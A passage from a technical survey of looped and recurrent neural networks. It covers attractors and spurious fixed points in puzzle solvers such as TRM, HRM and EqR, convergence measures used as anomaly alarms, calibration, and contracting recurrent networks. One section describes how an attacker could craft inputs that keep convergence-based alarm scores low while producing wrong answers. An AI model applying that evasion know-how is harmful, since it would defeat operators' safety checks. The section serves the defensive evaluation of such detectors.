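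The length of the delay depends on how close the state comes to the saddle. If each step multiplies the distance along the repelling direction by 1.2, a state that starts 0.001 away takes 38 steps to reach a distance of 1, and one that starts 0.000001 away takes 76. A state may pass several saddles on its way. In four looped models, including FPRM and Parcae, Lai and colleagues found that neighbouring starting states could take very different times to converge. On hard puzzles, the map of these times was a fractal, with fine detail at every scale.

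A small looped transformer learned to solve eight equations in eight unknowns using arithmetic modulo 3. Early in training, it had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong, and its states settled smoothly at the nearest one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points lost their stability and became saddles, and the model began to reach the true solution. Training can therefore remove spurious attractors, although the saddles left behind still slow the model down.

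### Unfinished runs, cycles and wandering states

A model that gives a wrong answer at the sixteenth segment may only need more time. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simplified successor to HRM with a single two-layer network. They ran two versions on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version without it, so more than two-thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished runs.

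In the attention version, the model never lost the solution on 859 of the 875 puzzles it solved. On the other 16, it lost the solution but recovered it by step 512. The state moved much less after reaching a solution, but on unsolved puzzles it kept moving a lot until the end.

Even at solved states, the network was not contracting in ordinary distance. At every state examined, one step enlarged some small disturbance, typically about 27-fold for solved puzzles in the attention version. After 16 steps, such a disturbance had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size in that version, but was still almost twice its original size in the version without attention. The state settles because the network contracts along the direction in which the state is moving, so convergence doesn't imply that the state would recover equally well from every disturbance.

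*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,320 Sudokus that a TRM still failed to solve with a budget averaging 6,400 steps per puzzle. The state had come to rest near a wrong fixed point in only 239 of them and was still moving irregularly in 4,073. Ren and Liu, by contrast, consider spurious fixed points the main limit on HRM's accuracy. The two models differ, so both findings could be right. HRM also stops after 16 segments, and over such a short run a state lingering near a saddle can look settled.

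A model can also give the right answer without settling. Take a state of two numbers, a and b, and the step

a → 0.5a + x, b → −b

If the output is a, the output converges to 2x. But b keeps changing sign, so the residual never reaches zero unless b starts at 0. The state of a large network can move in many directions without changing the answer. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) found mazes on which the state entered a cycle while the network's answer was correct.

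Shi and colleagues found both right and wrong answers in each of their four main classes of long-run behaviour: near a fixed point, on a cycle, in regular motion and in irregular motion. For example, TRM gave a correct answer on a Light-Up puzzle (placing lamps in a grid) with a state that repeated every three steps, and a wrong answer on a Tapa puzzle (shading cells) with a state that repeated every seven. They chose these examples to show what is possible, so the examples don't indicate how common each combination is.

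### Getting out of a wrong answer

Random noise does little to dislodge a model that has settled on a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues added noise to each of the 239 wrong resting states 16 times at each of seven strengths, the largest comparable to the size of the state. None of these 26,768 runs produced a correct grid within 64 further steps. Adding noise to the initial state and running the model again solved substantially more puzzles. The success rate of adding noise partway through a failed run fell sharply after only two steps.

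That timing may explain why adding noise works so well in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), which runs many copies of TRM and perturbs each one at every step from the beginning. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), this method solves 98.75% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

Ren and Liu kept HRM's architecture and varied the puzzle and the weights. They relabelled the puzzle's digits, for example by exchanging all the 1s and 4s, and translated the answer back. For the weights, they used ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They counted answers only from runs in which HRM's learned stopping rule had triggered, and chose the most common one. The table shows the percentage of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved.

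| Runs | Original training | With data mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

Data mixing adds 5 points to a single run but more than 11 when combined with both kinds of variation. The best result takes about a hundred runs per puzzle, because Ren and Liu used nine relabelled versions and ran every checkpoint on every version. On a set of hard mazes, the ten checkpoints alone raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%. Most failures on these mazes occurred because HRM could not stay at a solution, and spurious fixed points were rare.

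Relabelling probably helps because the puzzle enters every segment, so a relabelled version can have different fixed points. Shi and colleagues change the input more deliberately, by writing tentative digits into the puzzle and running TRM again. At one wrong fixed point, a tentative digit raised the residual from about 0.0000002 of the state's size to 0.225, and the state then moved away and reached the right answer. In small models for 4 × 4 Sudoku, they proved that changing the input can make a wrong attractor merge with an unstable fixed point and vanish, as happens to the upper fixed point of tanh(2z + x). Their search solved 99.70% of Sudoku-Extreme without using a checker to choose answers.

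### Training the attractors

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) tried to make correct answers easier to reach. They describe a model by its attractor landscape for a given puzzle, meaning which attractors exist, how large their basins are, and whether the attractors decode to correct answers. An attractor can be a fixed point, a cycle or a small region that holds the state. They distinguish four landscapes, which differ in whether running the model longer or restarting it from other states helps.

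| Landscape | More steps | More restarts |
|---|---|---|
| No correct attractor | No help | No help |
| Correct and wrong attractors | Help only in the correct basin | Help most |
| Correct attractor with a small or weak basin | Help the state settle once inside | Help it find the basin |
| Correct attractor with a broad, stable basin | Help reliably | Add a little |

Their model, EqR, has TRM's architecture but a different training procedure. HRM and TRM begin every run from the same state. EqR begins from random noise, so training covers more of the state space and penalises wrong answers wherever the run started. It also adds a little noise at each step:

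z → z + 0.95(f(z, x) − z) + 0.01ε

where ε is a fresh random vector. The noise is meant to stop the state from settling too early at a wrong answer.

EqR was tested on Sudoku-Extreme and on Maze-Unique, a set of 30 × 30 mazes that each have only one shortest path. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training and test procedure | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 16 steps | 84.8 | 44.9 |
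| Random starts, 16 steps | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| Random starts and noise, 16 steps | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| The same, 64 steps | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| The same, 64 steps and 128 restarts | 99.8 | 93.0 |

With 128 restarts, the program returns the answer from the run with the smallest average residual over its last three steps. It doesn't check the answer. Across the combinations of steps and restarts that Huang and colleagues tried, lower residuals were associated with lower error.

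With standard training, choosing the TRM run with the smallest residual could give worse results than a majority vote, because some runs converged to wrong answers. After the new training, choosing by residual worked better than the vote. Huang and colleagues therefore call convergence a learned proxy for correctness, not "a task-agnostic certificate".

The new training raised Sudoku accuracy by less than two points in a single run of 16 steps. Most of the remaining gain, up to 99.8%, came from using 512 times as much computation. When Shi and colleagues gave a standard TRM 6,400 steps and took the answer its stopping module scored highest, it solved 98.1% of puzzles. An EqR model that they trained themselves solved 98.8%.

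The training made a much larger difference on the mazes, but Huang and colleagues had deliberately shrunk the maze model to one narrow layer because larger models were almost perfect. Shi and colleagues confirmed that full-size TRMs solve 99.8% to 100% of Maze-Unique. The 93.0% is good evidence that the training helps a weak model, but not that solving Maze-Unique requires it.

### When a small residual goes with a correct answer

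Huang and colleagues worked out conditions under which a small residual would guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the step contracts with factor κ throughout a region around a fixed point z*, and z* decodes to the correct grid. Let γ be the smallest margin by which the right symbol beats its closest rival in any cell, and let G be a Lipschitz constant for these margins. Any state in the region then decodes correctly if its residual is below

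(1 − κ)γ / G

With κ = 0.9, γ = 2 and G = 10, the limit is 0.02. The proof combines the residual bound for contractions with the margin argument behind certified radii. But the proof assumes that z* is correct, which is what a user wants to find out. If z* is a spurious fixed point, the same calculation guarantees that the answer is wrong.

Ambiguous training data can prevent correct attractors from forming. In the original maze set used for HRM and TRM, most mazes have several shortest paths, but the data label only one as correct, so training penalises the model for finding any of the others. Huang and colleagues could not get stable training on these mazes. Running the model for longer had no effect or slightly worsened its results, and random starts and noise became counterproductive. They created Maze-Unique to remove this ambiguity.

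As a broader check, Shi and colleagues trained EqR on six kinds of puzzle using its developers' code and accepted any answer that followed the rules. The table compares EqR's accuracy when it chose its own answer with its accuracy when a checker could pick any correct answer it had produced. The last four puzzles are logic puzzles solved by placing lamps or shading cells.

| Puzzle | Standard TRM | EqR, own choice | EqR, with checker |
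|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Original mazes | 91.6% | 87.4% | 95.0% |
| Light-Up | 99.7% | 80.2% | 91.4% |
| Nurikabe | 83.8% | 57.7% | 77.1% |
| Tapa | 72.8% | 17.4% | 26.7% |
| Heyawake | 86.4% | 18.8% | 31.6% |

On Sudoku, EqR lost almost no accuracy when it chose among its own answers. On the other puzzles, it often produced a correct answer but returned a different one. It seldom produced a correct answer on Tapa and Heyawake, although a standard TRM solved most of the same puzzles. Logic puzzles like these normally have a single solution, so ambiguous labels probably don't explain the failures. Shi and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have found EqR's best settings, and their Tapa test had only 65 puzzles. Even so, the gaps are too large to assume that the same training will align residuals with correctness on a new task.

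EqR's improvements are also likely to apply more widely than Ren and Liu's. Data mixing trained HRM to stay at a solution, but the model could still settle on a wrong one, so Ren and Liu used voting. Their relabelling works only for tasks with a known symmetry, such as the interchangeable digits of Sudoku. EqR's random starts and noise don't require a known symmetry, so developers could try them on almost any looped model. But both methods need correct answers for training, and Huang and colleagues also needed them to discover that a low residual was a good sign.

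Both studies tested only tasks with checkable answers. When a language model summarises a report, many different summaries would be acceptable, but a training example usually contains only one. This resembles the ambiguous mazes, except that developers can't discard every report with more than one good summary. They could ask people to grade a sample of summaries and check whether those with lower residuals get better grades. Because EqR's results varied so much between puzzles, they would need to repeat this check for each new kind of task.

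## Convergence measurements as warning signals

An operator can measure how a network converges without knowing the right answer, and so could use these measurements as warning signals on unlabelled inputs. They include the residual at the end of the run, the number of steps the state takes to settle, where it settles, and whether different starting states lead to the same result.

A warning can mean that the input is unlike the training data or that the answer is wrong, and often only one of these is true. A network can fail on a difficult puzzle that resembles its training data, while the maze networks of Anil and colleagues solved mazes much larger than any they were trained on.

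Researchers usually grade a warning signal by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a signal that should be high on anomalies, this is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. The AUROC is 0.5 for a signal no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

### The final residual

Measuring the residual takes at most one more application of the step, and many solvers compute it anyway. The residual may plausibly be larger on unusual inputs. A DEQ's training works properly only if the solver gets close to a fixed point, so training tends to favour weights that allow this on the training examples, but nothing enforces it on other inputs. On an unusual input, the fixed point may repel nearby states, lie far from the starting state or not exist.

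The residual also depends on how long the solver runs. In the maze experiments of Anil and colleagues, one network left a residual of 11.83 on small, familiar mazes, where its accuracy was 99.96%, and a residual of 0.016 on much larger ones. An alarm based on the residual would have flagged the small mazes but not the larger ones. Much of the difference in residuals probably comes from the solver's limit, which was 40 iterations for the small mazes and 400 for the large ones. A second network, trained with more exact gradients, showed the same pattern, with residuals of 1.4 and 0.011. Residuals are therefore comparable only between runs with the same solver settings.

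Another of their maze networks ended in limit cycles, where the state repeats the same few values. Its accuracy was 99.98% with plain iteration and 99.97% with Broyden's method, although the two solvers reached different cycles. The cycles were small, with residuals of about 0.5% to 1.5% of the state's length. An alarm set at 2% would have missed them, while one set at 0.1% would have gone off on many mazes the network had solved.

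A large residual can be normal for a network on every input. The adversarially trained DEQ of Yang, Pang and Liu, for example, never came close to a fixed point. Other programs, such as the puzzle solver of Movahedi and colleagues, stop as soon as the residual falls below a tolerance. Almost every finished run then has a similar residual, so most of the information is in the number of steps.

A small residual is ambiguous because the state may have settled at a spurious fixed point. In *Flow Reasoning Models*, Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) trained the same puzzle-solving network in two ways and found that how often this happens depends on training. The network predicts the clean solution from a noisy version of it and its own previous prediction, then repeats this with the new prediction. They measured the residual as the difference between the probabilities in two successive predictions.

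The usual training method gives the network only predictions it made in a single pass. In use, the network feeds its predictions back many times, which produces states unlike any it was trained on. Trained this way, the network solved 32.6% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and its residual predicted whether a grid was correct with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. As the network took more steps, its residual shrank even as its error grew.

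Helbling and colleagues then trained the network on predictions from its own repeated runs, a method they call Fixed-Point Forcing, without changing the architecture or training objective. The network now solved 99.2% of puzzles, and the residual's AUROC rose to 1.00. They caution that convergence is still not "a formal certificate of correctness". At that solve rate, a test set of 1,000 puzzles would contain only about eight failures, too few to estimate how often wrong answers have a low residual.

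For open-ended text, a smaller residual need not mean a better result. In *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling*, Miele, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a model that begins with all words hidden and reveals them over several rounds, solving for a fixed point in each. Starting each solve from the previous round's fixed point cut the average residual after four iterations from 0.018 to 0.0054. But in their base model, this reuse sometimes made the text worse when more computation was available, as measured by how well another language model could predict the text. The state for a newly revealed word has to change the most, so reusing its old state can carry over outdated information. The researchers therefore reuse less of the old state for those words, even though full reuse gets closer to the fixed point.

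### The number of steps

Counting steps takes no extra computation, but the network has to run long enough for its outputs to settle on most inputs. *Enabling Uncertainty Estimation in Iterative Neural Networks* (Durasov, Oner and colleagues, 2024) uses a related measure that works with as few as three steps. At each step, the network receives the input and its own previous output, and the measure is the variance of the successive outputs. For example, the outputs 10, 10.1 and 10.1 have a variance of 0.002, while 10, 14 and 11 have a variance of 2.9.

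Durasov and colleagues justify this by comparison with networks that remove noise from data. Under certain conditions, the correction such a network makes to a point is towards more probable data. They suggest that each step of their network similarly moves the output towards more probable answers. If the training data determine the answer precisely, the probability has a sharp peak and the output reaches it quickly. If the data are noisy, the peak is broader and progress is slower. For an unfamiliar input, there may be no clear peak, so the output wanders.

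This argument has a gap, because the steps could also be small where the probability is nearly flat, and the resulting low variance would give a false impression of certainty. Their network is also trained to produce the right answer at every step, which is a different task from removing noise. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the derivation.

One simple test used a network trained on noisy points from a sine curve, with x between 1 and 6 and more noise at higher x. The network's outputs settled quickly at x = 2 and slowly at x = 5, where the data were noisier. At x = −2 and x = 7, outside the training range, they settled slowly or erratically. A high variance can therefore mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that similar training examples had inconsistent answers.

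They then tested how well the variance detects unfamiliar inputs. They compared it with an ensemble, which measures disagreement between five separately trained networks, and with MC-Dropout, which measures how much one network's output changes when random parts are switched off. The table shows AUROC.

| Normal inputs | Anomalies | Variance | Ensemble | MC-Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs, mostly of city centres | Aerial photographs of Massachusetts | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
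| Aircraft wing sections | The 200 best-performing sections | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Cars | The 200 best-performing shapes | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | Pictures of clothing | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.944 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | Pictures of clothing | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.615 |

The variance does about as well as the ensemble, except on cars. Training and running the iterative network takes about three times as long as for a single ordinary network, compared with five times for the ensemble. If the network already iterates, calculating the variance adds almost no computation.

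How well the variance detects anomalies depends heavily on the task. Telling digits from clothing is easy. On the aerial photographs, its AUROC of 0.67 means that a Massachusetts image scores lower than a normal one a third of the time. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, because the normal images are mostly urban and Massachusetts also has towns. The variance was better at predicting the error in the road maps. Its correlation with the actual error was 0.75 on the mostly urban images, compared with 0.79 for the ensemble, and 0.87 for a network trained and tested on Massachusetts, compared with 0.76 for the ensemble.

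The number of steps a network takes to converge can vary widely with input difficulty alone. EqR, the puzzle model of Huang and colleagues, settles within one to five steps on simple cases but takes far more on the hardest puzzles. The count also depends on the network's contraction rate, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* notes, so a count that is normal for one network may signal a problem in another.

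In *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026), the looped language model Ouro also took longer to settle on answers to harder questions. The study adapted Ouro to choose between listed options and read its probabilities after each of eight loops. Most answers settled by the fourth loop. The model's confidence, measured as the probability of its chosen option, kept rising after the answers settled, but its match with actual accuracy improved only up to the third loop. Extra loops can therefore make an answer look more certain than it is.

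Simpler signals already predict many wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that long solutions and those a model writes with low confidence are wrong more often. Early in the reasoning, the model's internal states added little to predictions across different questions after controlling for question difficulty. They still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A new warning signal should therefore have to predict errors better than confidence and difficulty do before anyone adopts it.

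### Agreement between starting states

Anil and colleagues measure path independence with the Asymptotic Alignment (AA) score, which compares the final states that a network reaches from different starts. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the algorithm is:

1. Run the solver on each input from the usual starting state, normally zero, to get the final states z₁ and z₂.
2. Exchange the states and run the solver again, so that x₁ starts from z₂ and x₂ starts from z₁. Call the new final states z₁′ and z₂′.
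3. Calculate the cosine similarity between z₁′ and z₁, which is z₁′·z₁ / (‖z₁′‖‖z₁‖), and do the same for z₂′ and z₂.
4. Return the average of the two similarities.

A score of 1 means that each of the two inputs led to a state pointing in the same direction as before. Anil and colleagues used larger batches, with ten starting states per input. To score a single input, one compares only that input's final states.

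The AA score can reveal a problem that the residual does not. With the step tanh(2z + x) and a start at zero, the inputs 0.001 and −0.001 lead to states near 0.96 and −0.96, and both residuals vanish. When the inputs exchange these states, each stays at the one it received, so the score is −1. With the contraction tanh(0.5z + x), the inputs 1 and 0.5 return to their own fixed points after the exchange, and the score is 1. A contraction scores 1 on every input, even an unusual one, so the score can serve as a warning only in a network where a score of 1 is not guaranteed.

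Each additional starting state requires one more solve per input. The operator can store final states from earlier inputs and use them as starts. Anil and colleagues preferred stored states to small random disturbances because stored states are spread over the region that the network uses. The cosine makes scores comparable between networks whose states differ in size, but it treats two final states that differ only in length as identical.

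Training optimizes a network to answer well from its usual starting state on familiar inputs, but it may leave other attractors in place. On an unusual input, the state may settle into one of those attractors, or the solver may diverge from some starting states, so the result depends on the starting state.

To check that the score measures path independence, Anil and colleagues searched for starting states that would lead the solver to a different final state. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to make the new final state as dissimilar as possible to the original one, with no limit on how far the starting state could move. They ran this test on 13-by-13 mazes and 64-bit strings. For each bit of a string, the network had to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even.

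| Network | Task | AA score | Accuracy | AA score under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | Mazes | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path-independent | Mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path-dependent | Bit strings | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Path-independent | Bit strings | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The path-dependent maze network solved most mazes when it started from zero, but the L-BFGS search found starting states from which it solved none. This is strong evidence that a low AA score identifies a fragile network, but the evidence that a high score identifies a safe one is weaker. The path-independent networks ran for up to 500 iterations, after which a small change in the starting state has almost no effect on the result. The gradient is then close to zero, so it gives the search little information about how to reach another basin, even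 if one exists.

Path independence also helped the networks solve harder problems. Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks on bit strings, starting half of the training examples from random noise. This raised both the AA scores and the accuracy on longer strings. Varying the number of training iterations at random had a similar effect, while penalising agreement between different starts lowered both. Because these experiments changed path independence directly, they are better evidence that it improves accuracy than the earlier correlation across networks.

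To be useful as a warning, the score must also differ between correct and wrong answers within a single network. Anil and colleagues scored individual strings of 16 to 256 bits using the 12 networks trained with random starts. Correct predictions mostly had high scores and wrong ones mostly had low scores, at both familiar and unfamiliar lengths. They recommend the score as a "sanity-check" that needs no labels. They show the two distributions but don't give an AUROC, so it is hard to say how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

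Runs that reached a fixed point or entered a limit cycle nearly always had high AA scores and correct answers. Low scores almost always came from runs where the solver diverged, and those answers were usually wrong. Checking for a very large residual would have caught most of these failures without a second solve. The main advantage of the AA score here is that it avoids false alarms when the state cycles harmlessly.

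A high score doesn't rule out a wrong answer, because every starting state may lead to the same spurious fixed point. A low score can mean only that the runs were too short. Some six-step networks trained with random starts had low scores and poor accuracy at their training depth, but both improved greatly when the networks ran for longer.

### Where the state comes to rest

The resting place of the state might also reveal an unusual input, if familiar inputs lead to a known set of attractors. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, tested this with autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder E, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers z, and a decoder D, which tries to rebuild the image from z. Fumero and colleagues turn it into an iterative network without any further training, by repeatedly decoding the state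 and encoding the result:

z → E(D(z))

The image sets only the starting state. Fumero and colleagues argue that common training methods, such as penalising large weights, tend to make this step contract near the training data. They prove that, under conditions including local contraction, each step moves the state towards states where encoded training images are more common. An unusual image may therefore start in a basin that contains no encoded training images, or approach a familiar attractor by an unfamiliar route.

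While training an autoencoder on handwritten digits, researchers compared runs that began from digits with runs that began from random noise. As training went on, the two sets of attractors became more alike, but the routes to them became easier to tell apart. Looking only at the final attractor would have discarded much of this information, so the researchers' score uses every state along the route. It is the average distance from each state to the nearest attractor found from training images.

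They tested it on an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, using the attractors of 2,000 training images. The anomalies came from four other collections of photographs. For comparison, a nearest-neighbour method scored each image by its average distance to encoded training images. The last two columns show the share of anomalies each method missed when its threshold let 95% of normal images pass.

| Anomalies | AUROC, attractors | AUROC, neighbours | Missed, attractors | Missed, neighbours |
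|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.912 | 0.426 | 29.6% | 100% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.910 | 0.324 | 30.0% | 100% |
| Texture | 0.926 | 0.894 | 25.9% | 34.5% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.913 | 0.686 | 29.9% | 86.4% |

The attractor score does well on all four collections, but the comparison is not very demanding. The nearest-neighbour method averaged the distances to 2,000 neighbours, so it mostly measured how far an image was from the training data in general. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on both sets of scenes, so it tended to rank anomalies as more normal than normal images. A better test of whether iteration helps would use the distance from the starting state to the nearest training image as the baseline.

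The operator has to find and store the training attractors only once, but each new image needs a full run, during which the program compares every state with the stored attractors. The method also needs a decoder, so it does not apply directly to a classifier. A DEQ has its own repeated step, but it uses the input at every repetition, so each input usually has its own fixed point. Measuring the distance to fixed points from training would therefore be much like an ordinary nearest-neighbour method.

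### What calibration guarantees

Using any of these scores as an alarm requires a threshold, which the operator can calibrate on normal inputs that the network did not train on. Suppose the operator scores 999 such inputs and sets the threshold at the 50th highest score. If the next input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

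This guarantee requires no assumptions about the network, not even that it converges. It would hold even if the score were a random number, in which case the alarm would miss 95% of anomalies. Calibration on normal inputs puts no limit on missed anomalies because it uses no information about anomalies. Testing on known anomalies estimates the miss rate only for those kinds of anomaly. Fumero and colleagues' score missed 26% to 30% of the photographs in their four collections, but this does not limit how many medical scans or deliberately altered photographs it would miss.

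The false-alarm rate is also an average over all normal inputs. If one input in ten is hard and every false alarm falls on a hard one, a 5% rate means that half of the hard inputs set off the alarm. False alarms are likely to concentrate on hard inputs in roughly this way if the signal rises with difficulty.

The guarantee no longer applies if normal use changes. For example, a long personality prompt made tokens that never settle about seven times as common in Huginn. An alarm for such tokens calibrated without that prompt would have gone off about seven times as often with it. Changing the solver, its tolerance or its iteration limit also requires a new calibration.

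### When anomalies are rare

Even an accurate alarm is mostly wrong if anomalies are rare enough. Suppose that it detects 95% of anomalies, gives false alarms on 5% of normal inputs, and that one input in 1,000 is an anomaly. Among 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are anomalies, and the alarm detects 95 of them.
- 99,900 are normal, and the alarm goes off on 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. If one input in ten were an anomaly, 68% of the alarms would be real. AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, so a signal that scores very well in a test can still produce mostly false alarms in use.

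For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.095% with the detection rate unchanged. Raising the threshold that far would normally cause the detector to miss many more anomalies. The operator would also need at least about 1,000 normal inputs to set such a threshold, and many more to set it precisely.

Whether 2% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the program can respond by running the solver longer or asking a second model, the operator can check about 5% of inputs and catch 95% of the anomalies. If each alarm stops a production line or wakes an engineer, people will soon ignore the alarms.

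### Attackers who know the signal

The detection rates above come from inputs that were not chosen to defeat the alarm. An attacker who knows how the alarm works can look for an input that produces the wrong answer while keeping the score below the threshold. With access to the network, the attacker can add a penalty for high scores to the usual attack loss and follow the gradient of the sum. The penalty can include the residual, the variance of the outputs and the distance to an attractor, because all three are calculated from the network's states. An attacker without gradients can try many small changes to the input and keep the ones that lower the score.

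The alarm makes the attack harder because the attacker has fewer inputs to choose from, but it stops the attack only if every harmful input within the permitted change triggers it. That seems unlikely for an alarm based on the residual, since Yang, Li and colleagues found that attacked images converged as well as unaltered ones, even though the attacks were not designed to make them converge. Random starting states would make the score from an agreement check harder to predict, but the attacker could look for inputs that score well on average over many starts.

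An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose by sending many harmless inputs that settle slowly. These false alarms would make real warnings hard to find and might lead the operator to raise the threshold. An operator who expects attacks should therefore test the alarm against people trying to fool it, as well as on unusual photographs.

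## Recurrence over time and outputs fed back as inputs

The networks discussed so far hold one input fixed while the state settles. A recurrent network receives a stream of inputs, one per time step, and carries its state from each step to the next:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

Because the input keeps changing, the state normally never comes to rest. Contraction can still make two copies of the network converge to the same path if they start in different states but receive the same inputs. If each step multiplies the distance between them by at most κ < 1, whatever the input, then after t steps they are at most κᵗ times their initial distance apart. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine helped make this comparison of neighbouring paths a standard tool of control theory in 1998.

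The effects of the network's starting state and of any later disturbance therefore fade over time. With κ = 0.9, a disturbance falls to 1% of its original size after 44 steps.

For this to work, distance must be measured the same way for all inputs. For example, a state might consist of two numbers, a and b. One input applies the step a → 0.5a + 10b, b → 0.5b, and another applies a → 0.5a, b → 0.5b + 10a. If either input is held fixed, every state converges to zero. But if the two inputs alternate, the state can grow about a hundredfold every two steps. Checking the spectral radius for each input separately would miss this growth.

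If the input changes slowly, the state follows the fixed point for the current input with a lag. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues bound this lag for continuous-time systems in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*. The bound is proportional to how fast the input changes and inversely proportional to the square of the contraction rate. The rate is squared because weak contraction lets the fixed point move further and also makes the state slower to follow it. In the step h → 0.9h + x, for example, the fixed point is 10x. If x rises by 0.01 per step, the fixed point rises by 0.1 per step, and the state ends up 0.9 behind it.

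### The price in memory

Contraction erases useful information as well as disturbances. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, compared a contracting network with a copy that starts from zero and sees only the last k inputs. If the inputs have size at most B and f has Lipschitz constant L in x, the two states differ by at most ε once

k ≥ log(LB / ((1 − κ)ε)) / log(1/κ)

With κ = 0.9, LB = 1 and ε = 0.01, k is 66. All inputs before the last 66 together move the state by at most 0.01, although the state can be as large as 10. Such a network can't use the first page of a book to interpret the last unless its output layer magnifies tiny differences.

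To measure how much performance networks lose when forced to contract, Miller and Hardt trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, which have learned gates that control what the state keeps. They then retrained both with that constraint. Lower numbers are better in the table, except for the flight queries.

| Task | Simple, free | Simple, contracting | LSTM, free | LSTM, contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
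| Bach chorales, error | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries, F1 score | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Requiring contraction barely hurt performance except in the LSTM language models, where perplexity rose by 18%. Contraction alone would probably raise it less, because Miller and Hardt imposed a much stricter condition on the LSTMs than contraction requires and reused training settings chosen for the unconstrained networks.

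They also argue that the free LSTMs were already forgetting. When they searched for pairs of states that these networks would push apart on real text, the networks still contracted over blocks of about 80 characters or 100 words. This helps explain why the free networks behave well in practice, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs, and the search may have missed the worst pairs.

Some tasks need memory that fades more slowly than exponentially. An influence that falls as 1/t is still at 1% after 100 steps, while 0.9ᵗ has fallen to 0.003%. In the experiments in *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), the larger the networks approximating slowly fading memory were, the smaller the weight errors they tolerated. Linear targets whose memory fades exponentially provably have approximations that avoid this problem.

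### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A less restrictive condition can make contraction cheaper. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, designed a large family of networks that contract for any choice of trainable parameters. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) contains a small DEQ. At each time step it solves

z(t) = σ(Dz(t) + Ch(t) + Ux(t))

for z(t), and then updates its memory:

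h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Bz(t) + Ex(t)

(Both equations also have constant terms.) So z settles within each time step, while h carries information from one step to the next.

Revay and colleagues measure the distance between two memory states by dᵀPd, where d is their difference and P is a positive definite matrix. They derive a matrix inequality that ensures this distance shrinks at every step, whatever the inputs. One block of the inequality requires 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ to be positive definite, which is the condition from their earlier equilibrium networks. A contracting REN therefore always has exactly one solution z(t), as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out.

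As in monotone networks, a formula produces weights that always satisfy the inequality. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix X, and most of the weights come from the blocks of XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for any positive ε.

A designer can also set a limit γ in advance for the whole sequence. If two input streams differ, the total difference between the outputs is at most γ times the total difference between the inputs. (Each total is the square root of the sum of squares over all time steps.)

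Revay and colleagues tested this on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet with a shaker mounted on its wing. The networks had to reproduce the readings of three accelerometers. For each network, they searched for the change in input that would alter the output most.

| Guaranteed limit γ | Largest ratio found | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
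| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| Finite but not set | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The tighter limits are close to the true sensitivity, but they nearly double the error. Contraction alone caused little loss of accuracy here. The REN without a set limit was slightly more accurate than an LSTM of similar size and much less sensitive, while an earlier contracting design had an error of 24%. A shaken airframe stops vibrating by itself, so a model of it doesn't need a long memory.

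The networks in the table use a simplified D, so the program can compute z(t) in a single pass, without a solver. Full RENs were no more accurate, so the guarantee of contraction over time was useful here but the inner equilibrium was not.

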